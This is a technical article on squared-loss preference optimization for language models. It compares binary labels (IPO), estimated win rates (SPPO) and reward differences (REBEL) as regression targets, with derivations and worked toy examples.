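# Regression targets in preference optimization: binary labels, estimated win rates and reward scores

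## What squared-loss preference training fits

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. A human or AI judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred one more probable. Several methods do this by least squares. For each pair, they calculate how much more training has raised the log-probability of one response than that of the other, and fit this difference to a target number. The target can be the judge's single verdict, another model's estimate of the win rate, or the difference between two scores from a reward model. The loss has the same form in every case, so most differences between the methods follow from how that loss treats an arbitrary target.

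### Preference data and the regularized objective

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) defines preference data as draws of a prompt x, two candidate responses y and y′, and a label of 0 or 1 that indicates which response won. Ordinary maximum likelihood training uses samples of the text the model should learn to produce, whereas preference data contain only the outputs of competing models and a label for each pair.

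A policy, in this literature, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a language model is one example. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, draw both responses independently from a behaviour policy μ and treat the verdict as a biased coin flip. The bias is P(y beats y′), the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y. (Everything below holds for one prompt at a time, so x drops out of the notation.)

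Many methods assume that a single number per response, the reward score r(y), lies behind these probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model makes the assumption exact:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change the probabilities, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The model also rules out cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

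Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after its fine-tuning on example answers. The standard objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from the reference:

maximize E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] under π, which is zero only when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

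The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), summed over all responses.

Azar and colleagues prove in a few lines that the solution is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score, π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the normalizing constant. We call this the tilted distribution. Dividing the objective by β and combining its two terms under one logarithm gives the sum over y of π(y)·log[π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/π(y)]. The numerator equals Z·π*(y), so the sum equals log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

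In a toy case, the reference policy is uniform over three possible responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 4, 1 and 0. Under Bradley–Terry, A beats B with probability σ(3) = 0.953, A beats C with probability σ(4) = 0.982, and B beats C with probability σ(1) = 0.731. With β = 1, the exponential weights are 54.6, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives a tilted distribution of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Doubling β to 2 flattens the distribution to 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100.

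### How the normalizing constant drops out

For a real language model nobody can compute Z, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(y) = β·log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtracting the equation for y′ from the equation for y removes it:

r(y) − r(y′) = β·h(y,y′), where h(y,y′) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_ref(y′)], taken at π = π*.

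The quantity h is the log-ratio gap, and anyone with access to the two models can compute it for any policy π. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts β·h through the logistic function and fits it to verdicts by maximum likelihood. The least-squares methods instead pick a target T for the pair and minimize

L(π) = E[(β·h(y,y′) − T)²].

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, derive this loss with T equal to a difference of reward scores. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study the same loss with a fixed reference policy and prove that its minimizer also maximizes the regularized objective. Their theorem requires a finite reward, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and pairs that cover all responses, but it does not require the Bradley–Terry model. In the toy case at β = 1, the fit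 must produce gaps of 3 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 1 between B and C, which the distribution 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 does.

The loss does not require T to be a reward difference, and other methods use other values. Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, uses the verdict itself. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, uses win rates from a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that the first would win.

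| Target | T for the pair (y, y′) | A against C in the toy case | Method, and its symbol for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | +1/2 if y won, −1/2 if y lost | +1/2 with probability 0.982, otherwise −1/2 | IPO: τ |
| Estimated win rate | estimated P(y beats y′) − 1/2, or the difference between the win rates of y and y′ against a stated policy | 0.482 for the pair itself, if the preference model is exact | SPPO: 1/η |
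| Reward score | r(y) − r(y′) | 4 | REBEL: 1/η |

The idea of using one least-squares method to fit different pairwise measures predates language models. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which ranks films and other items from incomplete ratings, lists average score differences, win-loss margins and log-odds as interchangeable inputs.

Notation differs between the papers. SPPO and REBEL call η a learning rate, so a large η means a weak pull towards the reference. Both train in rounds and replace π_ref in h with the policy from the previous round. SPPO also fits the two responses separately, moving β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] towards y's win rate minus 1/2, with a constant in place of β·log Z. *S-SPPO* (2026), a later variant, also describes SPPO as regression of the log-ratio on a shifted win rate. When both fits are exact, subtracting one from the other gives a log-ratio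 gap fitted to a difference of win rates, which the loss above covers.

Papers differ on whether the binary target in IPO is 1/2 or 1. Azar and colleagues begin with labels of 1 and 0 and count each recorded comparison twice, with label 1 when the winner comes first and label 0 when the loser does. With h now measured from winner to loser, the two terms are (β·h − 1)² and (β·h)². Their sum equals 2(β·h − 1/2)² plus a constant, so the effective target is 1/2. Wu and colleagues write IPO's target as 1, and Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as the case in which the winner has reward 1 and the loser 0, which also makes the difference 1. Since (β·h − 1)² = 4·((β/2)·h − 1/2)², a target of 1 at some β gives the same policy as a target of 1/2 at half that β. Anyone who compares reported values of β across papers has to check which target each paper uses.

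### Only the average target counts in an unlimited sample

A target can vary even when the pair stays the same. Two raters may disagree about A and B, and a judge model may give a different answer on a second run. Write m(y,y′) = E[T | y,y′] for the average target of a given pair. Then

E[(β·h − T)²] = E[(β·h − m)²] + E[Var(T | y,y′)].

The error β·h − T equals (β·h − m) + (m − T), where m is the average target for the pair. Squaring this sum gives the cross term 2(β·h − m)(m − T). For a given pair, β·h − m is fixed and m − T averages to zero, so the cross term also averages to zero. The average squared error is therefore the squared distance between β·h and m, plus the variance of T around m.

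The policy appears only in the distance term, so random error in the targets that averages to zero for every pair raises the loss without changing the minimizer. This holds even if no policy the network can represent matches m exactly.

Binary labels can scatter widely around their mean. For B against C in the toy case, T is +1/2 with probability 0.731 and −1/2 otherwise, so its mean is 0.231 and its variance is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. No policy can bring the expected loss on that pair below 0.197. The best prediction is 0.231, which is also the target a perfect preference model would give, so with unlimited data both targets train the same policy.

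That statement depends on two conditions. The first is an unlimited sample. With only a few labels per pair, the fit follows the sample averages, which can be far from m. The second is that the errors average to zero for each pair. If a judge favours longer answers, or if someone has flipped a fraction of the verdicts, m itself changes, and more data only estimates the wrong value more precisely. Label noise, meaning verdicts that differ systematically from the intended preference, therefore shifts the fit even with unlimited data, while target variance, meaning random scatter around the right mean, does not.

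### The fit has one score per response

Define the score of a response y as s(y) = β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. For any policy π, the log-ratio gap h(y,y′) scaled by β is the difference between the two responses' scores, β·h(y,y′) = s(y) − s(y′). The gap from A to C must therefore equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C.

Reward differences already have this form, but win rates generally don't, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. In the toy case, the centred win rates are 0.453 for A over B, 0.231 for B over C and 0.482 for A over C. The first two add up to 0.684 rather than 0.482, so no policy matches all three, and minimising the squared loss gives a compromise between them.

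The compromise has a simple description when both responses are drawn independently from μ and m is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the responses flips its sign, as it does for all three targets in the table. Adding a constant to s changes no gap, so we can assume that s averages zero under μ. The description then follows from expanding E[(s(y) − s(y′) − m(y,y′))²].

The square of the score difference averages to 2E[s(y)²], because the two responses are independent and each score averages zero. The cross term is −2E[(s(y) − s(y′))·m(y,y′)]. Exchanging the names y and y′ turns −s(y′)·m(y,y′) into s(y)·m(y,y′), so the cross term equals −4E[s(y)·m(y,y′)]. Averaging over y′ first turns this into −4E[s(y)·b(y)], where

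b(y) = E[m(y,y′)], with y′ drawn from μ,

is the average target of y against a random opponent. The remaining term, E[m²], does not involve the policy. Completing the square gives

L(π) = 2E[(s(y) − b(y))²] + a constant.

By antisymmetry b averages zero under μ, so s = b is an allowed choice and the best one. If the network can represent it, the learned policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(b(y)/β).

Training on pairs thus produces a tilted distribution whatever the target, but b(y), the average target for y against draws from μ, replaces the reward. For reward scores, b(y) is r(y) minus the mean reward under μ. In the toy case with uniform μ, the rewards 4, 1 and 0 have a mean of 5/3, so b(y) is 7/3, −2/3 and −5/3, and the tilted distribution is 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, as before. For verdicts, b(y) is the probability that y beats a random draw from μ, minus 1/2.

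Azar and colleagues prove this averaging result for labels of 0 and 1, whose mean, P(y beats y′), is antisymmetric only after subtracting 1/2. The extra 1/2 does not affect the result because it multiplies h in the cross term, and h averages to zero when the two responses come from the same distribution.

In social choice theory, an item's average result against all opponents is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* derives it as the least-squares score when every pair of items has equal weight, and *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) presents least squares as the way to extend Borda to incomplete and unbalanced comparisons. The logistic loss is closely related. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that a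 Bradley–Terry fit projects the observed preference probabilities onto the Bradley–Terry family, measuring distance by KL divergence instead of the squared error used in least squares. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), reward learning under Bradley–Terry approximates Borda, which favours broad acceptability over depth of support.

The averaging discards any cyclic part of the preferences. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and all pairs are equally common. Each response has an average target of zero, so the fitted scores are equal, the learned policy is the reference policy for every β, and all the information in the verdicts is left in the residual.

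It matters that both responses are drawn independently from a single μ. When some pairs are more common than independence would make them, the fit follows a more general equation, which the 2008 ranking paper gives for arbitrary pair weights. In that equation, s(y) equals the weighted average of m(y,y′) + s(y′) over the opponents y has met, so a narrow loss to a strong opponent can count for more than a win over a weak one. With centred win rates as targets, the fitted gap between A and C is 0.549 if all pairs are equally common and 0.684 if the data never compare A with C directly. With reward differences as targets, the gap is 4 in both cases, because the target is already a difference of scores and the fit can be exact on every pair. REBEL can therefore draw one response from the current policy and the other from an offline dataset, as Gao and colleagues allow, without changing the ideal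 solution.

Coverage matters for every target. Azar and colleagues prove that the minimizer is unique when μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses and the policy is restricted to that set. They also show that uniqueness can fail otherwise. Suppose π_ref is uniform over three responses, and μ chooses the first or the second with probability 1/2 each and never the third. The loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities but does not constrain the third, so a policy can put almost all its probability on the third response, which nobody has judged, and still reach the same minimum as the tilted distribution.

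## The case for binary labels

A binary label takes the least computation of the three targets, because the verdict is already in the dataset and no second model has to turn it into a win rate or a score. Azar and colleagues designed IPO around this target mainly because they wanted a method whose regularization towards the reference policy still works when the verdicts are one-sided.

### Maximizing a win rate instead of a reward

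Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives:

maximize E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y from π and y′ from a fixed policy μ.

Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of a probability. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(y beats y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so this choice reproduces the regularized reward objective that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are based on. RLHF trains a reward model first and then optimizes the policy against it.

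Azar and colleagues trace the problem to log-odds, which grow without limit. A rise in the probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.731 adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does a rise from 0.99 to 0.996. If raters always prefer y to y′, the log-odds are infinite and the optimal policy never produces y′, however large β is. Small samples often produce such unanimous preferences. Even if the true probability is 0.8, three raters will all choose y about half the time, which makes the estimated probability 1. The problem is less severe for RLHF in practice, according to the same paper, because reward models tend to underfit such data and return finite scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

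IPO sets Ψ(q) = q. Write w(y) for the win rate of y against μ, that is, the average of P(y beats y′) over y′ from μ. The objective becomes

maximize E[w(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y from π,

and its solution is the tilted distribution with w in place of the reward, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/β). Since w lies between 0 and 1, training can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by at most a factor of e^(1/β). The penalty therefore keeps its force even when every verdict goes the same way.

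The objective doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. Win rates exist for any set of preferences, cycles included, and there is no intermediate reward model whose errors the policy could inherit. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, describe the problem as a game in which the learner picks a strategy against an opponent who always plays μ. (Online IPO, a variant from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), draws the responses from the policy in training instead.)

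### Why one verdict can replace a win-rate difference

The solution satisfies β·h(y,y′) = w(y) − w(y′) for every pair. Least squares could fit β·h to that difference directly, but nobody knows w, and estimating it for a single response would take many comparisons. Azar and colleagues put the recorded verdict I(y,y′) in its place, which is 1 if y won and 0 if y lost, and minimize

E[(β·h(y,y′) − I(y,y′))²], with y and y′ independent draws from μ.

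For an individual pair, using a binary label in place of w(y) − w(y′) looks like a mistake, because the label averages to P(y beats y′), which generally differs from w(y) − w(y′). In the toy case with rewards 4, 1 and 0 and a uniform μ, A beats C with probability 0.982, but their win rates against μ are 0.812 and 0.262, a difference of about 0.55.

The two losses still have the same minimizer, because the fit depends only on each response's average target against opponents from μ. Subtracting 1/2 from every verdict does not change the fit, and it makes the average for y equal to w(y) − 1/2. A target of w(y) − w(y′) averages to w(y) minus the mean of w over μ. That mean is 1/2, since two draws from the same policy are equally likely to win. Both targets therefore give y the same average, and so the same fitted score.

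Each comparison in a dataset lists a winner y_w and a loser y_l. Counting every comparison in both orders merges the verdicts 1 and 0 into the single target 1/2. Azar and colleagues add that counting both orders lowers the variance of the loss. After the loss is divided by β², IPO minimizes the mean of (h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2β))² over the dataset.

An example with two responses shows that binary labels and win rates lead to the same fit. Suppose y₁ beats y₂ with probability P. The target for β·h(y₁,y₂) is +1/2 in a fraction P of the records and −1/2 in the rest, so the best fit is the mean, P − 1/2. Under a uniform μ, and counting a response against a copy of itself as a tie, the win rates are (1/2 + P)/2 for y₁ and (3/2 − P)/2 for y₂, which also differ by P − 1/2. With a uniform reference policy, the learned probability of y₁ is σ((P − 1/2)/β). Azar and colleagues work through P = 1, where this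 becomes σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.622 at β = 1, and close to one half when β is very large. DPO gives y₁ a probability of 1 in all these cases.

### Independent draws, many labels and the choice of μ

The proof requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same μ. A dataset that always pairs a model's answer with a human-written one doesn't meet this condition. Pairs of identical responses can still be left out, because they add only a constant to the loss (Hu, Kong and colleagues, *Explicit Preference Optimization*, 2025).

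The proof also concerns averages, and real datasets may have too few labels for those averages to converge. Fisch and colleagues expect many practical datasets to have one label, or at most a few, for each prompt and pair of responses, while the policies have billions of parameters.

Even with unlimited labels, the result depends on μ, because the win rate w is measured against responses drawn from μ. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and both always beat a large set of poor responses. If μ puts 98% of its probability on the poor responses and 1% each on A and B, the win rates of A and B differ by only 0.004. If μ instead puts 50% each on A and B, they differ by 0.2, and the learned gap is fifty times as large. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the preferences, shifting μ towards better responses widens the gaps between the best ones. However,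 this shift also makes the policy less varied.

The order of the responses can also depend on μ. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, and B always beats C. Under a uniform μ, the win rates are 0.567 for A and 0.633 for B, so IPO favours B even though A beats every rival. If μ draws A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, A leads B by 0.52 to 0.47. Chen and colleagues show that for any given set of preferences with such an overall winner, some μ puts it first, but no single μ does so for every set. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, IPO ranks the responses correctly under any μ. The drawback of dropping the model is that the sampling policy becomes part of what the method optimizes.

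### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible actions, and left language models to future work. In the first two experiments, the policy was a softmax over three logits. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.01 and mini-batches of nine records, and repeated each run with ten seeds.

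In the first dataset, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, once each. DPO converged to always choosing a at every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when β was large. Under a uniform μ, the win rates of a, b and c are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. With a uniform reference policy, the formula for π* then gives them probabilities of 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230 at β = 1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

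In the second experiment, which included an action that never wins, DPO reportedly drove that action's probability to zero regardless of β, while IPO lowered it gradually as the penalty weakened. Azar and colleagues consider this the more common danger, since most responses in a small dataset appear rarely and many never win. But the dataset printed in the paper can't produce that result. It contains one win of a over b and one of b over a, and c appears in no pair, so neither loss has a gradient that moves c's logit. Adding one record in which a beats c would produce the described behaviour, because DPO would then push c's probability to zero and IPO would multiply the ratio of c to a by exp(−1/(2β)).

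A third test used four actions, with a cycle among the first three. y₄ beats each of the others with probability 0.75, while y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.99 but loses to y₃ and y₄ with probability 0.75. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄ and DPO favoured y₁. Azar and colleagues attribute this difference to the extreme 0.99 preference. IPO's choice follows from the win rates under a uniform μ, which are 0.688 for y₄ and 0.498 for y₁. DPO's choice is harder to explain, because if all pairs are equally common, minimizing the DPO loss matches each action's predicted number of wins to its actual number, which should also rank y₄ first. Uneven sampling or incomplete optimization could account for the difference. The evidence that IPO limits overfitting is much stronger than the evidence that it chooses better actions.

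### Does every pair get the same margin?

Every record in the IPO loss has the target 1/2, whether the winner was slightly better or far better. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that this exaggerates weak preferences and understates strong ones. Rho's method, MADPO, trains a reward model to estimate how large each preference is and reweights the DPO loss accordingly. On summaries of Reddit posts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an AI judge preferred MADPO to IPO by a net 65 to 68 percentage points (wins minus losses), which Rho attributes to IPO's uniform margin. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because MADPO also uses a logistic loss instead of a squared one, and Rho tried only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for β. Fisch and colleagues, in their own summarization tests, searched IPO's coefficient up to 25.

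The objection holds for a single record but not for a pair with many records. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the first response, 60 targets are +1/2 and 40 are −1/2, so their mean is 0.1. If 95 prefer it, the mean is 0.45. Contradictory labels shrink the margin for close pairs, which is why the two-response case gives P − 1/2.

With one rater per pair, nothing cancels within the pair. Both pairs in the example get a target of 1/2, and for the close pair there is a 40% chance that the target favours the less popular response. Whether labels still average out then depends on how much the policy shares between pairs. A linear model makes this exact. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, consider policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a feature vector φ(x,y), up to normalization, as when training changes only the last layer of a network.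 With a uniform reference policy, h is the inner product of the parameters θ with φ(x,y_w) − φ(x,y_l). IPO then becomes ordinary linear regression with the solution

θ = (1/(2β))·(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ1,

where each row of X is the feature difference for one record and 1 is a column of ones.

All the targets in this regression are equal, but the fitted margins can differ. Suppose the only feature is 1 if an answer cites a source and 0 otherwise, and every pair has one answer of each kind. Each row of X is then +1 if the answer with a source won and −1 if it lost. If answers with a source won in a fraction q of the pairs, the solution is θ = (q − 1/2)/β. Each prompt has only one label, but the regression averages the labels across prompts as if they were all for the same pair.

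At the other extreme, a model with enough separate features can match every record exactly, and then every pair gets the same margin. (The section on target variance below covers large networks that fit single labels exactly.) Ramesh and colleagues also note that the solution's stability depends on the rank of X. If the feature differences don't span every direction, XᵀX has no inverse, and the data do not determine θ in the missing directions. Averaging also disadvantages raters in the minority, because the fit follows the majority. To address this, Ramesh and colleagues keep the closed form but weight each record, giving more weight to groups of raters whose preferences the policy fits badly.

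Another criticism, from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), is that IPO adds its margin to whatever log-ratio the reference policy already has. If the reference makes the loser more probable than the winner by a factor of e⁸, and β is 0.1, an exact fit adds 5 to the log-ratio of winner to loser and still leaves the loser e³ times more probable. This is how a KL penalty should behave, and a smaller β permits a larger correction.

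Hu and colleagues make a related complaint that IPO and DPO treat prompts where the reference is already ideal like any others. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy trained with either method must get worse on these prompts if it improves on those where the reference does poorly. For example, suppose raters prefer the first of two responses 80% of the time and the reference already produces it with probability 0.8. IPO at β = 1 raises this probability to 0.844, which is a loss if the ideal is to reproduce the raters' proportions. But any method that tilts the reference towards preferred responses has the same effect, even with perfect reward scores, so the objection applies to the shared objective and not to binary labels.

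*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a more practical problem. IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but it does not keep either probability near its reference value. Both responses can become a thousand times less probable without changing h. This is the coverage problem again, because a real dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible responses and probability can move to the rest.

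### Adding a verdict to a chain

Fisch and colleagues give another objection in their Proposition 7. When the reference policy is indifferent between three responses and the only verdicts are that A beats B and B beats C, IPO can fit both exactly. Each gap is one target unit (1/2 on the scale of β·h), so A and C end up two units apart. Adding the verdict that A beats C makes the loss proportional to 2(g − 1)² + (2g − 1)², where g is the gap between neighbours in units. This loss is smallest at g = 2/3, so the extra verdict reduces the distance from A to C from 2 units to 4/3.

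Fisch and colleagues argue that the third verdict agrees with the first two and should strengthen the case for A over C, yet it brings the scores of A and C closer together. In their bandit tests, they also used pessimistic DPO, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss to keep the policy near the reference. It gave almost the same solution with and without the third verdict.

The smaller number is the correct one for IPO's objective. With all three pairs present once, the data match a uniform μ, apart from the identical pairs that don't affect the fit. A beats B and C and ties with itself, so its win rate is (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/6. C wins only its half of a tie, which gives 1/6. The difference is 2/3, or 4/3 target units. (These are also the verdicts and win rates of the first bandit experiment.)

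The spread of 2 comes from data that break the sampling assumption. If μ can draw both A and C, and the draws are independent, A must sometimes be compared with C, but in the chain it never is. A spread of 2 units would also require the win rates of A and C to differ by 1. For these preferences they differ by 1 − (μ(A) + μ(C))/2, which approaches 1 only when μ almost always draws B, so that comparisons between A and C become vanishingly rare next to comparisons with B. The spread of 2 is therefore an overestimate, which the third verdict corrects.

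That answers the objection to IPO's objective, but dataset builders still have to deal with the effect. For n responses in a strict order, Fisch and colleagues prove that a chain of neighbouring comparisons gives a spread of n − 1 units, while the full set of pairs gives 2(n − 1)/n. With ten responses, that is 9 units against 1.8. On the scale of β·h, the full set's spread always stays below 1, in line with the limit on win rates, but a long chain's spread can be many times larger than 1. The bound meant to protect IPO from one-sided verdicts therefore holds only if the pairs come from something close to independent sampling.

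## The case for estimated win rates

IPO's result depends on μ, the policy that supplies the opponents. Self-play removes the need to choose μ by using the current policy as the opponent and repeating the update. Each round requires the win rate of a response against the current policy. SPPO estimates this win rate with a preference model and uses the estimate as the regression target.

### Playing against the current policy

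Let w_t(y) be the win rate of y against π_t, the policy at the start of round t. The exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)·exp(w_t(y)/β) / Z_t,

where Z_t is the normalizing constant. This is IPO's solution with π_t in place of both μ and the reference policy.

Repeating the update can correct the ranking error from the previous section, where A beats both B and C with probability 0.6 and B always beats C. Under a uniform μ, IPO favours B. In self-play, A's win rate minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5·π_t(C). C starts with probability 1/3, so B gains on A in the first round. But C has the lowest win rate in every round, so its probability keeps falling. Once it is below 0.2, A gains on B, and the policy ends up always choosing A.

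A policy that always chooses A is the Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning no rival policy beats it more than half the time. When preferences are cyclic, the equilibrium is a mixture. For example, if A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the equilibrium policy chooses each response with probability 1/3.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that each round improves on the last if the update is solved exactly. The update maximizes the win rate against the current policy π_t minus β·KL(π ‖ π_t). The current policy scores 1/2 on that objective, so the new policy π_{t+1} beats it with probability at least 1/2 + β·KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

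A policy can beat the previous one and still be further from the equilibrium. In the cyclic case, one round at β = 1 changes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C to 0.523, 0.257 and 0.220, and the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy rises from 0.070 to 0.075. In every round of this game, the divergence changes by log Z_t − 1/(2β), because the uniform policy scores exactly 1/2 against any opponent. This change is never negative. Z_t is the average of exp(w_t(y)/β) under π_t, and the average of w_t(y) is 1/2, so Z_t is at least exp(1/(2β)) because the exponential function is convex.

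The convergence theorem applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, which is equivalent to picking one round's model at random for each response. Wu and colleagues adapt a 1999 result by Freund and Schapire on repeated games. They prove that after T rounds, the best win rate any rival can achieve against the average policy exceeds 1/2 by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, provided that 1/β shrinks at the same rate. In their experiments, they evaluate each round's policy separately rather than the average.

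### How SPPO builds its target

Taking logarithms of the update gives the value that each response's log-ratio should reach:

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = w_t(y)/β − log Z_t.

SPPO fits this equation for one response at a time, with 1/(2β) in place of log Z_t. Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and, in a second set of runs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They divided about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset into three parts and used one part per round. Each round has four steps:

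1. The current policy generates K = 5 responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares them. For each pair it returns a relative score s(y,y′), and σ(s(y,y′)) is the estimated probability that y wins.
3. Averaging a response's five probabilities, including a tie with itself, gives its estimated win rate ŵ(y).
4. The responses with the highest and lowest average relative scores go into the training set, and the policy is fitted by least squares so that log[π(y)/π_t(y)] approaches (ŵ(y) − 1/2)/β for both.

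PairRM's scores need not be transitive, so the method can represent cycles. But step 4 selects by average score while the target uses average probability, and the two can disagree. Suppose one response has a score of 8 against one rival and −0.5 against the other three, while a second response has 0.5 against the first and 1 against the rest. The first has the higher average score, 1.3 against 0.7, but the lower win rate, 0.53 against 0.66. Selection by score brings back the unbounded log-odds that IPO was designed to avoid. (Keeping only the extremes also biases the estimates, which the section on random error covers.)

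### Why fit each response separately?

IPO allows the probabilities of both responses in a pair to fall. Wu and colleagues consider this a serious weakness when each prompt has only one pair, and they cite earlier experiments in which DPO lowered the loser's probability but barely changed the winner's.

Their comparison uses a pair with a certain winner. Let a and b be β times the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. SPPO's loss is (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)², and IPO's, with the target they assign to it, is (a − b − 1)². Expanding the squares shows how the two are related:

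(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)².

SPPO's loss is thus half of IPO's plus a penalty on the sum of the two log-ratios. The penalty is smallest when the winner's log-probability rises by as much as the loser's falls, so it discourages both from falling together.

Wu and colleagues point out that SPPO compares each response with several others, while IPO's loss uses a single pair. They also link SPPO to policy gradients, which raise the log-probability of sampled responses in proportion to reward. In the gradient of SPPO's loss, the win rate acts as the reward and the normalizer as a baseline, a constant subtracted from the reward to reduce variance. Any constant baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so they argue that the normalizer doesn't have to be exact.

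### Comparing a response with itself

The tie in step 3 makes every target too small. If q is a response's average probability of beating the other K − 1 responses, then

ŵ(y) − 1/2 = ((K − 1)/K)·(q − 1/2).

With five independent samples and an accurate preference model, q is an unbiased estimate of the win rate, so ŵ(y) is biased towards 1/2. A response that is certain to beat the other four gets 0.9 instead of 1. (In the toy cases with three responses, counting the tie is correct, because a policy that is uniform over three responses does draw the same one a third of the time. A language model rarely writes the same long answer twice.)

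Multiplying every target by (K − 1)/K has the same effect as multiplying β by K/(K − 1). The effective β is therefore 1.25 times the stated value at K = 5 and twice the stated value at K = 2. Any experiment that varies K while holding β fixed, as Wu and colleagues' ablation does, also varies how strongly the policy is regularized towards the previous one. At K = 2, when a is certain to beat b, the targets for a and b are +1/4 and −1/4, and the difference between them is 1/2, which is IPO's target.

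### A constant in place of the normalizer

If log Z_t is replaced with 1/(2β), no probability distribution can meet the resulting targets unless all win rates are equal. The targets (w_t(y) − 1/2)/β average to zero under π_t, but log[π(y)/π_t(y)] averages to −KL(π_t ‖ π), which is negative for every policy other than π_t. When win rates are unequal, a policy that met all the targets would have to differ from π_t and also have zero divergence from it, which is impossible.

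The table shows the size of the error in a toy case with rewards 4, 1 and 0, a uniform starting policy, exact win rates and 1/β = 4.

| Response | Win rate | Target for log[π/π_t] | Probability needed to meet the target | Tilted distribution | Best least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.812 | 1.246 | 1.159 | 0.755 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.426 | −0.295 | 0.248 | 0.162 | 0.210 |
| C | 0.262 | −0.951 | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.117 |

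The required probabilities add up to 1.536, and A's alone is above 1. Every target is too high by the logarithm of that sum, 0.43 nats (units of natural logarithm). Subtracting this amount from each target would give the tilted distribution. Least squares instead fits the distribution closest to the uncorrected targets, which is flatter than the tilted one.

The flattening has an exact description. Let e = log Z_t − 1/(2β) be the error in the constant. Expanding the square shows that SPPO's population loss equals the loss with the correct normalizer plus

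2e·KL(π_t ‖ π),

apart from a term that doesn't depend on π. The constant therefore adds a second penalty for leaving the previous policy. Since e is never negative, the error always makes the update more cautious. A constant above log Z_t would reverse the sign and reward the policy for moving away.

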